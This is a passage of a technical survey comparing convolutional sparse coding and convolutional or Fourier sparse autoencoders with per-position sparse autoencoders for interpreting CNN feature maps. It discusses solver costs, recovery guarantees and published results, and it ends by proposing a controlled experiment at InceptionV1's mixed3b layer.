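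The objective is not jointly convex in the kernels and codes, so the result can depend on the starting values. Bristow and Lucey report that repeated runs reach solutions of similar quality but with slightly different kernels. An interpretability study should therefore check which kernels reappear across runs, as with an ordinary SAE.

### The Fourier method and its cost

Bristow and colleagues introduced a faster method in 2013, based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM keeps two copies of the codes. One copy, z, fits the data, the other, y, is sparse, and a third variable v accumulates the differences between them. Each iteration has three steps:

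z ← the minimiser of ½‖X − Dz‖² + (ρ/2)‖z − y + v‖²

y ← z + v, soft-thresholded by λ/ρ

v ← v + z − y.

Here Dz is short for Σ_m d_m * z_m, and ρ controls how strongly differences between the copies are penalized. The second and third steps treat each coefficient separately, so they take little computation. The first step solves a least-squares problem over all the coefficients at once. At mixed3b, with M = 3,840 kernels and P = 784 positions, this problem has about three million unknowns.

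The Fourier transform breaks this problem up. It turns convolution into multiplication at each frequency, which leaves 784 separate systems of 3,840 equations. Solving one of them directly still takes on the order of M³ operations, or 57 billion. But if the input has one channel, the matrix at each frequency is only ρI + aaᴴ, where the vector a holds the complex conjugates of the kernels' values at that frequency. Wohlberg (2014), in *Efficient convolutional sparse coding*, solved such systems with the Sherman–Morrison formula. If b is the right-hand side, the solution is

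z = (1/ρ) · (b − a (aᴴb) / (ρ + aᴴa)),

which takes a number of operations proportional to M instead of M³. The Fourier transforms, which take about MP log P operations, then become the largest cost.

Feature maps lose most of this advantage because they have many channels. With C channels, the matrix contains C terms of the form aaᴴ. The formula can be applied once per term, which takes about C²M operations at each frequency. Wohlberg introduced this approach for learning kernels from several images. Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg find it very effective for colour images, which have three channels, but recommend other methods when there are many more channels. One of these is FISTA, which adds momentum to iterative shrinkage. In FISTA, extra channels only add terms to a sum. The table compares approximate costs for one photograph at mixed3b.

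| Step | Multiplications | With 3,840 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder of a per-position SAE | CMP | 1.4 billion |
| One pass of shrinkage, 3×3 kernels | 18CMP | 26 billion |
| One least-squares step of ADMM, using the formula C times | C²MP | 690 billion |

A hundred passes of shrinkage would take 1,800 times as many multiplications as the SAE's encoder. Skipping the zero coefficients when computing the reconstruction would save nearly half of those multiplications. If the dictionary is fixed, much of the ADMM step can also be computed once and reused for every photograph, but the dictionary keeps changing during learning.

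Memory is another obstacle because the standard algorithms keep the codes of all training images. In their main comparison, Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg learned 64 kernels of 8×8 pixels from at most 40 greyscale images of 256×256 pixels. The codes for 40 such images contain 168 million coefficients, about as many as the codes for 56 photographs would at mixed3b with 3,840 atoms. Gorton's SAEs used about 1.28 million photographs. To approach that scale, a convolutional method would have to process photographs in batches and discard their codes, as online algorithms do. Work on faster solvers continues, for example in *Efficient ADMM-based Algorithms for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2021) and *Efficient Chambolle-Pock based algorithms for Convoltional sparse representation* (2025).

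ADMM can also be unstable when it learns the kernels. In *Convolutional Dictionary Learning*, Chun and Fessler (2017) ran an ADMM algorithm with its recommended settings, and the kernels it learned failed to capture the structure of the training images. Garcia-Cardona and Wohlberg found that learning is more stable if the kernel update uses the sparse copy y instead of z.

The Fourier transform also treats the grid as if its left edge touched its right edge. A 3×3 kernel centred on the outer ring would wrap around to the opposite side, which matters most on small grids. Padding the grid and excluding the padding from the squared error can reduce this effect.

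### Nearly parallel atoms

Even a perfect solver may not find the code that generated a feature map, because different codes can produce almost the same map. The kernel (1, 2, 1)/√6 and a copy shifted by one position have an inner product of 2/3, where 1 would mean they were identical. Smoother, wider kernels overlap more with their shifted copies. A Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of two positions has an inner product of 0.94 with its nearest copy, so a little noise can move its coefficient to the next position.

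With several channels, the inner product between a kernel and its shifted copy also depends on how the vectors within the kernel differ. If a and b have length 1, the kernel a, b, a, scaled to length 1, has an inner product of 2(a · b)/3 with a copy shifted by one position. This is zero if a and b are perpendicular, and 2/3 if they are the same. A kernel for a distinctive arrangement of parts is therefore easier to locate than a kernel for a uniform texture.

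The largest absolute inner product between any two different atoms, including shifted copies, is the dictionary's mutual coherence, μ. A classical theorem guarantees that standard algorithms find the true code if the number of nonzero coefficients is less than

½ (1 + 1/μ).

This is of little use for convolutional models, because it limits the number of nonzero coefficients in the whole signal, regardless of its length. Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, proved that the same limit can apply locally, so the total number of nonzero coefficients can grow with the signal. For kernels of length n, they count the nonzero coefficients, over all kernels, in each stretch of 2n − 1 neighbouring positions, which are the positions that can affect one window of length n. If every stretch is below the limit and there is no noise, no other code within the limit reproduces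 the signal exactly. Two standard algorithms then find the true code. Basis pursuit minimises the L1 norm among exact reconstructions, and orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time.

Papyan and colleagues tested this with two kernels of length 64 designed to have low coherence. They achieved a coherence of μ = 0.09, which gives a limit of ½(1 + 11.1) = 6.06, or at most six nonzero coefficients in any 127 neighbouring positions. They describe the bound as far from tight, because it covers the worst case and the algorithms usually do better.

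For the kernel 1, 2, 1, the limit is 1.25, so the theorem covers only motifs at least five positions apart. In two dimensions, the stretch becomes a 5×5 block for 3×3 kernels. A code with one atom per position would have 25 nonzero coefficients in each block, and the guarantee would require a coherence below about 0.02. Since coherence is a maximum, a single texture kernel with the same vector at all nine offsets raises it to at least 2/3. The theorem is therefore unlikely to cover a dictionary learned from real feature maps. It also assumes the dictionary is already known, so it does not show that learning finds the right kernels.

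Noise weakens the guarantee near the limit. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, give a bound for the sparsest code, in this local sense, that fits the data to within the noise. If the noise has squared length ε² and no stretch has more than k nonzero coefficients, the squared error of the code is at most

4ε² / (1 − (2k − 1)μ).

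With μ = 0.09, this is about 7ε² for three coefficients per stretch, but 400ε² for six.

The L1 penalty can also favour an uninformative code. Rey-Otero and colleagues coded a photograph using 64 fixed kernels of 8×8 pixels, ranging from a constant patch to fine ripples. The constant kernel dominated, and about 70% of positions had no active kernel. When they coded each patch separately with the same 64 kernels, the codes used a wider variety of kernels. The convolutional code can build complicated shapes by overlapping simple kernels at different positions, so it uses the other kernels less. Rey-Otero and colleagues warn that if the kernels were learned this way, most would receive too few updates to learn properly. They propose penalising activity in the most crowded neighbourhood instead of total activity. On a feature map, the equivalent of the constant kernel would be one that repeats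 the same channel vector at every offset.

### The forward pass of a CNN

A convolutional neural network (CNN) already computes something close to a convolutional sparse code. Papyan and colleagues consider a model with several layers, in which the coefficient maps of each layer are themselves a sum of kernels:

X = D₁Z₁,  Z₁ = D₂Z₂,  …,  Z_K−1 = D_K Z_K.

Here X is the image, and D_i Z_i places the kernels of layer i at the positions given by the coefficient maps Z_i. To estimate Z₁, one can take the inner product of every kernel with the image at every position, subtract a threshold β₁, and set negative results to zero:

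Ẑ₁ = ReLU(D₁ᵀX − β₁).

A convolutional layer with the same kernels as its weights and −β₁ as its bias computes exactly this estimate, Ẑ₁. Using Ẑ₁ as the input to the next layer gives an estimate of Z₂, and so on. The network's forward pass therefore approximately codes an image under this model, with one round of thresholding per layer.

The approximation can be rough. In the example of 1, 2, 1, no threshold gives the right code, even though the signal fits the model perfectly. The inner products of the scaled kernel with the signal are 0.41, 1.63, 2.45, 1.63 and 0.41. A threshold of 0.5 leaves three active positions, and placing the kernel at all three gives roughly 0.5, 1.7, 2.5, 1.7, 0.5 instead of 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. A threshold of 1.7 leaves only the correct position, but with a coefficient of 0.75 instead of 2.45.

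Papyan and colleagues prove that suitable thresholds identify the correct positions and kernels under certain conditions. If r is the ratio of the smallest nonzero coefficient to the largest, the number of nonzero coefficients per stretch must, without noise, be less than

½ (1 + r/μ).

With μ = 0.09, this allows three coefficients if r is 0.5 and only one if r is 0.1. The conditions must hold in every layer, and the bound on the error grows with depth. The analysis also leaves out pooling, assumes that the grid wraps around, and proves the result for a threshold that keeps large negative values, which a ReLU discards. Running several passes of iterative shrinkage in each layer would remove the dependence on r, but ordinary CNNs do not do this.

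One experiment tested the theory on artificial one-dimensional signals, with one kernel per layer. The first layer's kernel had 29 values and moved six places at a time, which gave a coherence of 0.000244. At that coherence, the noise-free limit for basis pursuit is about 2,049 nonzero coefficients per stretch, far more than the nine coefficients a stretch contains. A layer with hundreds of overlapping kernels is a much harder case.

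None of this shows that the activations of a trained CNN follow the layered model. The formulas match for any weights, including random ones, because the match concerns only how the network computes its output. The layered model also requires that each layer can be reconstructed from the kernels and activations of the next. Training a network to predict correct labels does not enforce this.

In *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling*, Sulam, Papyan and colleagues (2017) call the forward pass a "very crude" way of finding the codes and note that its codes do not satisfy the model's equations. They also show that with unsuitable kernels, the model may contain no signals of interest. For example, a 3×3 kernel with nonzero weights on 64 channels turns one coefficient in Z₂ into 576 nonzero values in Z₁, which should also be sparse. They therefore train the kernels to satisfy the model, which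 ordinary CNN training does not do.

If the layered model holds, the kernels of the next layer form a convolutional dictionary for the current feature map. One could test this by keeping those kernels fixed, solving for sparse codes, and measuring how much of the feature map's variance they explain. If random kernels of the same size explained as much with equally sparse codes, the network's own kernels would have no special role as a dictionary, and the model would not describe that layer.

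## Do convolutional dictionaries work better in practice?

Most experiments with convolutional dictionaries use images instead of network activations, and the baselines are dictionaries for whole images or separate patches. Those baselines need extra atoms to represent the same pattern at different positions. A per-position SAE uses the same atoms everywhere on a feature map, so much of the reported advantage may disappear when the baseline is a per-position SAE.

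### Filters for recognising objects

Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition*, trained a convolutional dictionary on large image windows. Training on separate patches usually produces only oriented edges, but their dictionary also contained corners, crosses, gratings and centre-surround patterns. They report that convolutional training makes the codes at neighbouring locations less redundant.

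Kavukcuoglu's thesis describes the method in more detail. It adds a term to the convolutional sparse coding objective,

α Σ_m ‖z_m − F_m(X)‖²,

which trains a fast encoder F to predict the codes that the slow solver finds. After training, the encoder supplies the features by itself, much like the encoder of an SAE.

The thesis tests 64 filters of 9×9 pixels, learned convolutionally from greyscale photographs, on the object recognition dataset Caltech-101. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's output reached 57.1% accuracy with one type of encoder and 57.3% with another. An earlier system with patch-trained filters had reached 52.2%. It used the first type of encoder, so the improvement probably comes from the convolutional training. Fine-tuning the filters on the labels narrowed the gap, with the convolutional filters reaching 57.6% and 56.4% and the patch-trained filters 54.2%.

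The thesis also describes a border problem that would be worse on small feature maps. If every kernel must fit inside the image, only one placement of a 9×9 kernel covers a corner pixel, while 81 cover a central pixel. Coefficients near the border can then grow much larger than the others, so Kavukcuoglu reduces the weight of the error there. On a 7×7 feature map with 3×3 kernels, only nine of the 49 positions would be covered by the maximum of nine placements.

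### Winner-take-all autoencoders

A convolutional autoencoder can reconstruct an image perfectly without learning anything about it. If a kernel has a weight of 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, the encoder copies the image into a map and the decoder copies it back. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) found that randomly switching off inputs and hidden units did not prevent this copying. An autoencoder with 16 maps made 16 copies of the image, so it could use the remaining copies when it lost half of its hidden units.

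Their solution keeps only the largest value in each map during training and sets the rest to zero. With 16 maps, the decoder receives 16 numbers. If its kernels only copied pixels, it could restore at most 16 of the 784 pixels in a 28×28 image. An 11×11 kernel can fill in 121 pixels from one number, so training lowers the error by giving the kernels shapes that occur often in the images, such as pen strokes.

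A further rule, lifetime sparsity, compares each atom's largest value in each image across a batch. With 100 images and a limit of 5%, each atom stays active only in the five images where this value is highest. Atoms can then specialise in patterns that most images lack. Every batch also updates every atom, which avoids dead atoms.

A per-position SAE prevents copying by limiting how many atoms are active at each position, so it doesn't need the rule of one active position per map. The rule would also work badly for many feature maps. For a photograph of a lawn, for example, the SAE could use the grass atom at only one position.

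Makhzani and Frey turned both rules off after training and fed the encoder's pooled output to a linear classifier. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and earlier results for k-means, a clustering method trained on separate patches. In stacked models, each new dictionary is trained on the output of the previous one.

| Maps | Patch-trained k-means | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 62.3% | 68.9% |
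| 256 | 70.2% | 72.3% |
| 4,000 | 79.6% | – |
| 256 and 1,024, stacked | – | 77.9% |
| 256, 1,024 and 4,096, stacked | – | 80.1% |
| 1,600, 3,200 and 3,200, stacked | 82.0% | – |

The advantage of convolutional training fell from 6.6 percentage points with 64 maps to 2.1 with 256. Makhzani and Frey attribute this to the shifted copies in patch-trained dictionaries, which waste a larger share of a small dictionary's capacity. With 4,000 maps, a single layer of patch-trained features did better than the two-layer winner-take-all model. SAEs usually have thousands of atoms, so even if they had this redundancy, it might not hurt them much.

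The winner-take-all encoder was also deeper, with three convolutional layers where k-means used one layer of features. In tests on photographs of house numbers, Makhzani and Frey found that several layers of small kernels worked significantly better than one layer of larger ones, so some of the advantage on CIFAR-10 may come from the deeper encoder. On the house numbers, their single-stage model reached 88.5%, below the 90.6% of k-means, and their stacked model reached 93.1%.

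On handwritten digits, the convolutional model with 128 maps had an error rate of 0.64%, compared with 1.20% for a fully connected version with 2,000 hidden units that used only lifetime sparsity. This result again favours sharing atoms across positions, which a per-position SAE already does.

The stacked models show that convolutional dictionaries can be trained on feature maps. Kavukcuoglu's thesis also trains one this way, with 4,096 kernels that connect 64 first-stage maps to 256 second-stage maps. However, these feature maps came from the encoders of other sparse dictionaries, not from a network trained to classify images.

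### Sparsity over atoms and positions

*Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) compares three kinds of SAE trained on images. The ordinary SAE flattens a whole image or patch into one vector and gives each atom a single coefficient. Each atom is therefore a picture as large as the input, with its content in a fixed position, unlike an atom of a per-position SAE.

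Their convolutional SAE has small kernels and a coefficient map for each atom. The Fourier SAE also has coefficient maps, but it stores each kernel as Fourier coefficients. Its kernels can span the whole image, and leaving out high frequencies makes them smooth. The design comes from neural operators, networks that scientists use to solve differential equations. Tolooshams and colleagues prove that the two SAEs are equivalent if the Fourier SAE keeps all frequencies and its kernels are limited to the same size as the convolutional SAE's.

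The Fourier SAE makes its code sparse in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a full map for every atom.
2. It keeps the k maps with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. This is concept sparsity.
3. In each remaining map, it keeps the s largest values. This is domain sparsity.

The decoder then places the kernels at the remaining positions and adds them up, using at most k·s coefficients. When Tolooshams and colleagues removed the limit on positions, the model no longer learned localised patterns. The copying problem that Makhzani and Frey describe may explain this, since a full map can hold a copy of the image.

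### The moving-digit test

Tolooshams and colleagues tested whether codes stay stable when a pattern moves by shifting handwritten digits across a 48×48 canvas over 20 frames. They encoded each frame separately and compared the most active atoms in consecutive frames. The ordinary SAE kept switching atoms as the digit moved. The Fourier SAE used almost the same atoms throughout, and the active positions in those atoms' maps followed the digit.

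The architectures largely determine this result. The ordinary SAE's atoms are fixed in place, so it needs different atoms for each position of the digit. A per-position SAE should pass the test as easily as the Fourier SAE, because its codes shift with the feature map. The test therefore shows an advantage to sharing atoms across positions, but not to giving them spatial extent.

Another test measured how many atoms from a model with k = 50 reappear in models with larger k. The Fourier SAE kept more of its atoms, but the scoring favoured it because Fourier atoms could be shifted relative to each other to find the best match and ordinary atoms could not.

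### Reconstruction with equal numbers of coefficients

Tolooshams and colleagues mostly compare models with the same number of active atoms, but acknowledge that this is not the same as equal sparsity, because an active atom in the Fourier SAE can have several coefficients. In one test on 32×32 images, each active atom could appear at about five positions. The table compares the Fourier SAE with the ordinary SAE both at equal numbers of active atoms and at equal sparsity. Each model had 1,000 atoms, and each Fourier kernel was as large as the image, so the dictionaries were about the same size.

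| Fourier SAE: active atoms | Fourier SAE: coefficients | Variance explained by Fourier SAE | By ordinary SAE with as many atoms | By ordinary SAE with as many coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 50 | 19.2% | 6.5% | 17.7% |
| 100 | about 500 | 50.8% | 23.0% | 58.4% |
| 200 | about 1,000 | 62.2% | 35.3% | 72.1% |

With the same number of coefficients, the Fourier SAE is slightly ahead of the ordinary SAE at 50 but clearly behind at 500 and 1,000. Each of its coefficients also contains more information, since it specifies one of 1,024 positions. The last row is a less informative comparison because the ordinary SAE can use every atom for every image.

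The Fourier SAE does worse on small grids. On 8×8 patches, it explained 62% of the variance with about 30 coefficients, while the ordinary SAE explained 80% with 25. A small grid has fewer positions where the same kernel could be useful. The late feature maps of many classifiers are about this size, although each position has hundreds of channels.

Tolooshams and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of every image into the same random order. This hardly affects an ordinary SAE, which treats the pixels as an unordered list, but it destroys the spatial patterns that kernels could reuse. With 100 active atoms on 32×32 images, the Fourier SAE's explained variance fell from 50.8% to 37.3%, while the ordinary SAE's stayed at 23%. The Fourier SAE therefore benefits from spatial structure, but even without that structure, it explains more variance than an ordinary SAE with the same number of active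 atoms because it has extra coefficients.

### Kernel size and computing cost

The kernel size of a convolutional SAE affects its reconstruction and the kind of atoms it learns. Tolooshams and colleagues measured how concentrated each atom is with the Hoyer score, which is 1 if a single pixel is nonzero and 0 if all pixels have the same magnitude. They also measured how much the median score varied between models with different numbers of active atoms. A low variance means that atoms stay about equally localised when the number of active atoms changes.

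| Model (32×32 images) | Variance of median score (×10⁻⁴) | Highest variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 5×5 kernels | 6.66 | 60.2% |
| Convolutional, 10×10 kernels | 35.5 | 67.8% |
| Convolutional, 15×15 kernels | 69.7 | 71.0% |
| Convolutional, 20×20 kernels | 71.0 | 84.5% |
| Fourier, some high frequencies removed | 1.04 | 79.5% |
| Fourier, all frequencies | 0.03 | 94.5% |

Larger kernels reconstructed the images better, but their median score varied more. The Fourier SAE with all frequencies did best on both measures. However, every model used five positions per active atom, so a larger kernel could cover more of the image with the same number of coefficients. A full-sized Fourier kernel also has 41 times as many values per channel as a 5×5 kernel. The comparison of stability depends on the statistic too, since the variance of the mean score was about the same for 20×20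 kernels (6.55) as for the Fourier SAE without some high frequencies (6.40). A stable score doesn't show that the atoms are correct, because two sets of atoms can be equally concentrated but represent different things.

The Fourier SAE takes considerably more computation than the ordinary SAE:

| Image size | Atoms | Ordinary SAE, images per second in training | Fourier SAE, images per second in training |
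|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 1,000 | 13,893 | 5,901 |
| 32×32 | 1,000 | 10,551 | 1,515 |
| 16×16 | 10,000 | 11,308 | 598 |

In a test with 24,000 atoms and inputs of 2,048 numbers, memory use rose from 1.1 to over 20 gigabytes. Tolooshams and colleagues argue that comparing models with equal reconstruction quality would be fairer, because the Fourier SAE can reach the same quality with about a tenth as many atoms.

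These ratios are a poor guide to the computation needed on feature maps, because the Fourier SAE is slow partly from computing a whole map for each atom, which a per-position SAE also does. At mixed3b, an encoder with 3×3 kernels would take nine times as many multiplications as a per-position encoder with the same number of atoms, or about 13 billion per photograph instead of 1.4 billion.

### A convolutional encoder with a shared decoder

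The SAE variant in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* combines a convolutional encoder with the decoder of a per-position SAE. TopK keeps 64 atoms at each position. Each coefficient affects the reconstruction only at its own position, so the atoms have no spatial extent and encoding the earlier pattern a, b, a still takes three coefficients.

Neighbouring vectors can help the encoder find the best code, but they don't change what that code is. With a fixed dictionary, the error at position p depends only on x_p and z_p, so the best code with 64 atoms is a function of x_p alone, and a perfect per-position encoder would find it. Real encoders are imperfect, and neighbouring vectors are correlated with x_p, so they may help the encoder predict which atoms belong in the best code.

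A convolutional encoder would not necessarily fill holes in an atom's map, because its training loss, unlike Spatial-SAE's, does not compare neighbouring codes.

Neighbouring positions could help more if the model's target differs from its input. The paper calls its model a transcoder, which usually means a network that predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. If the layer has 3×3 kernels, its output at position p depends on the surrounding vectors, which a per-position encoder does not receive. The paper's training objective allows a separate target, though the paper presents the model as a variant of the SAE.

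The experiments used a convolutional network from the DINOv3 family, with a 16×16 feature map and 768 channels. The researchers trained the dictionary on a million ImageNet photographs until it explained 85% of the variance. They then compared three ways of generating images that strongly activate a given atom. For each of 100 atoms, people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly four generated images shared a concept. The paper's method averaged about 2.9, and the other two each averaged about 2.

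These ratings suggest that many of the atoms respond to patterns people can recognise. They don't show whether the convolutional encoder helped, because all three methods used the same dictionary.

### A fair comparison on feature maps

None of these experiments compares a per-position SAE with a convolutional dictionary on the activations of a trained classifier. A direct test could use mixed3b in InceptionV1, where earlier research provides known features to look for. It could train three models on the same photographs:

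| Model | Encoder kernels | Decoder kernels | Weights with 3,840 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-position SAE | 1×1 | 1×1 | 3.7 million |
| Convolutional encoder, shared decoder | 3×3 | 1×1 | 18.4 million |
| Convolutional dictionary | 3×3 | 3×3 | 33.2 million |

Comparing the first two models would show whether the encoder benefits from neighbouring vectors, and comparing the last two would show whether atoms benefit from spatial extent. All three should train on batches of whole feature maps. Otherwise the per-position SAE could do better just because its shuffled batches contain more independent samples.

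The models should have the same total number of active coefficients per photograph. An average of 16 per position would give a total of 12,544, which each model could distribute freely over the grid. The test should also include much smaller totals, partly because which model is better may depend on sparsity, as it did for the Fourier SAE.

Another reason is that overlapping kernels are hard to learn. Tolooshams and colleagues generated one-dimensional signals from ten known kernels and measured the cosine similarity between the learned kernels and the true ones. The similarity rose from 0.33 to 0.94 when an average of 0.3 active kernels covered each point, but only to 0.56 when the average was 4.75. With 12,544 active 3×3 kernels at mixed3b, about 144 would cover each position. Kernels should be easier to tell apart with mixed3b's 480 channels than with one, but it is unclear whether this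 would make up for so much overlap.

With the same number of atoms, the convolutional dictionary would have nine times as many weights as the per-position SAE. A second per-position SAE with 34,560 atoms would have as many weights as the convolutional dictionary. If the convolutional dictionary did better than the smaller SAE but not the larger one, its advantage could come only from having more weights.

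A useful control, suggested by the pixel-shuffling experiment, would be to rearrange the 784 positions in the same random way for every photograph and retrain the models. The shuffling should not affect the per-position SAE. If the convolutional dictionary kept its whole advantage, that advantage would not depend on which vectors are next to each other.

One could measure how much useful information each model preserves by replacing the feature map with its reconstruction, running the rest of InceptionV1, and recording the change in classification accuracy. Reconstruction error alone can be misleading because a direction's variance may not reflect how much it affects the network's output. Reconstruction error in the outer ring of the grid should be reported separately, since convolutional kernels may fit poorly there.

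Drawn curves would make a good test because their orientation, radius and position are known. One could vary these and check whether each orientation has an atom that responds to it but not to straight lines or very different orientations. Shifting a curve by eight pixels moves it one position on the grid, so the same atom should respond one position further along. Shifting it by four pixels, or half a position, would test whether aliasing makes a different atom respond. The test could also count the coefficients used for each curve, since a per-position SAE might need three for an arc that a convolutional kernel covers with one.

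Kernels may add few new features at mixed3b, because a single channel vector there already has a receptive field up to 91 pixels wide, and a 3×3 kernel would widen it only to 107. In the early 3×3 convolution, the field is 19 pixels wide and neighbouring positions are four pixels apart, so the same kernel would widen it to 27. Repeating the test there would give a convolutional dictionary a better chance of finding patterns that no single channel vector contains.
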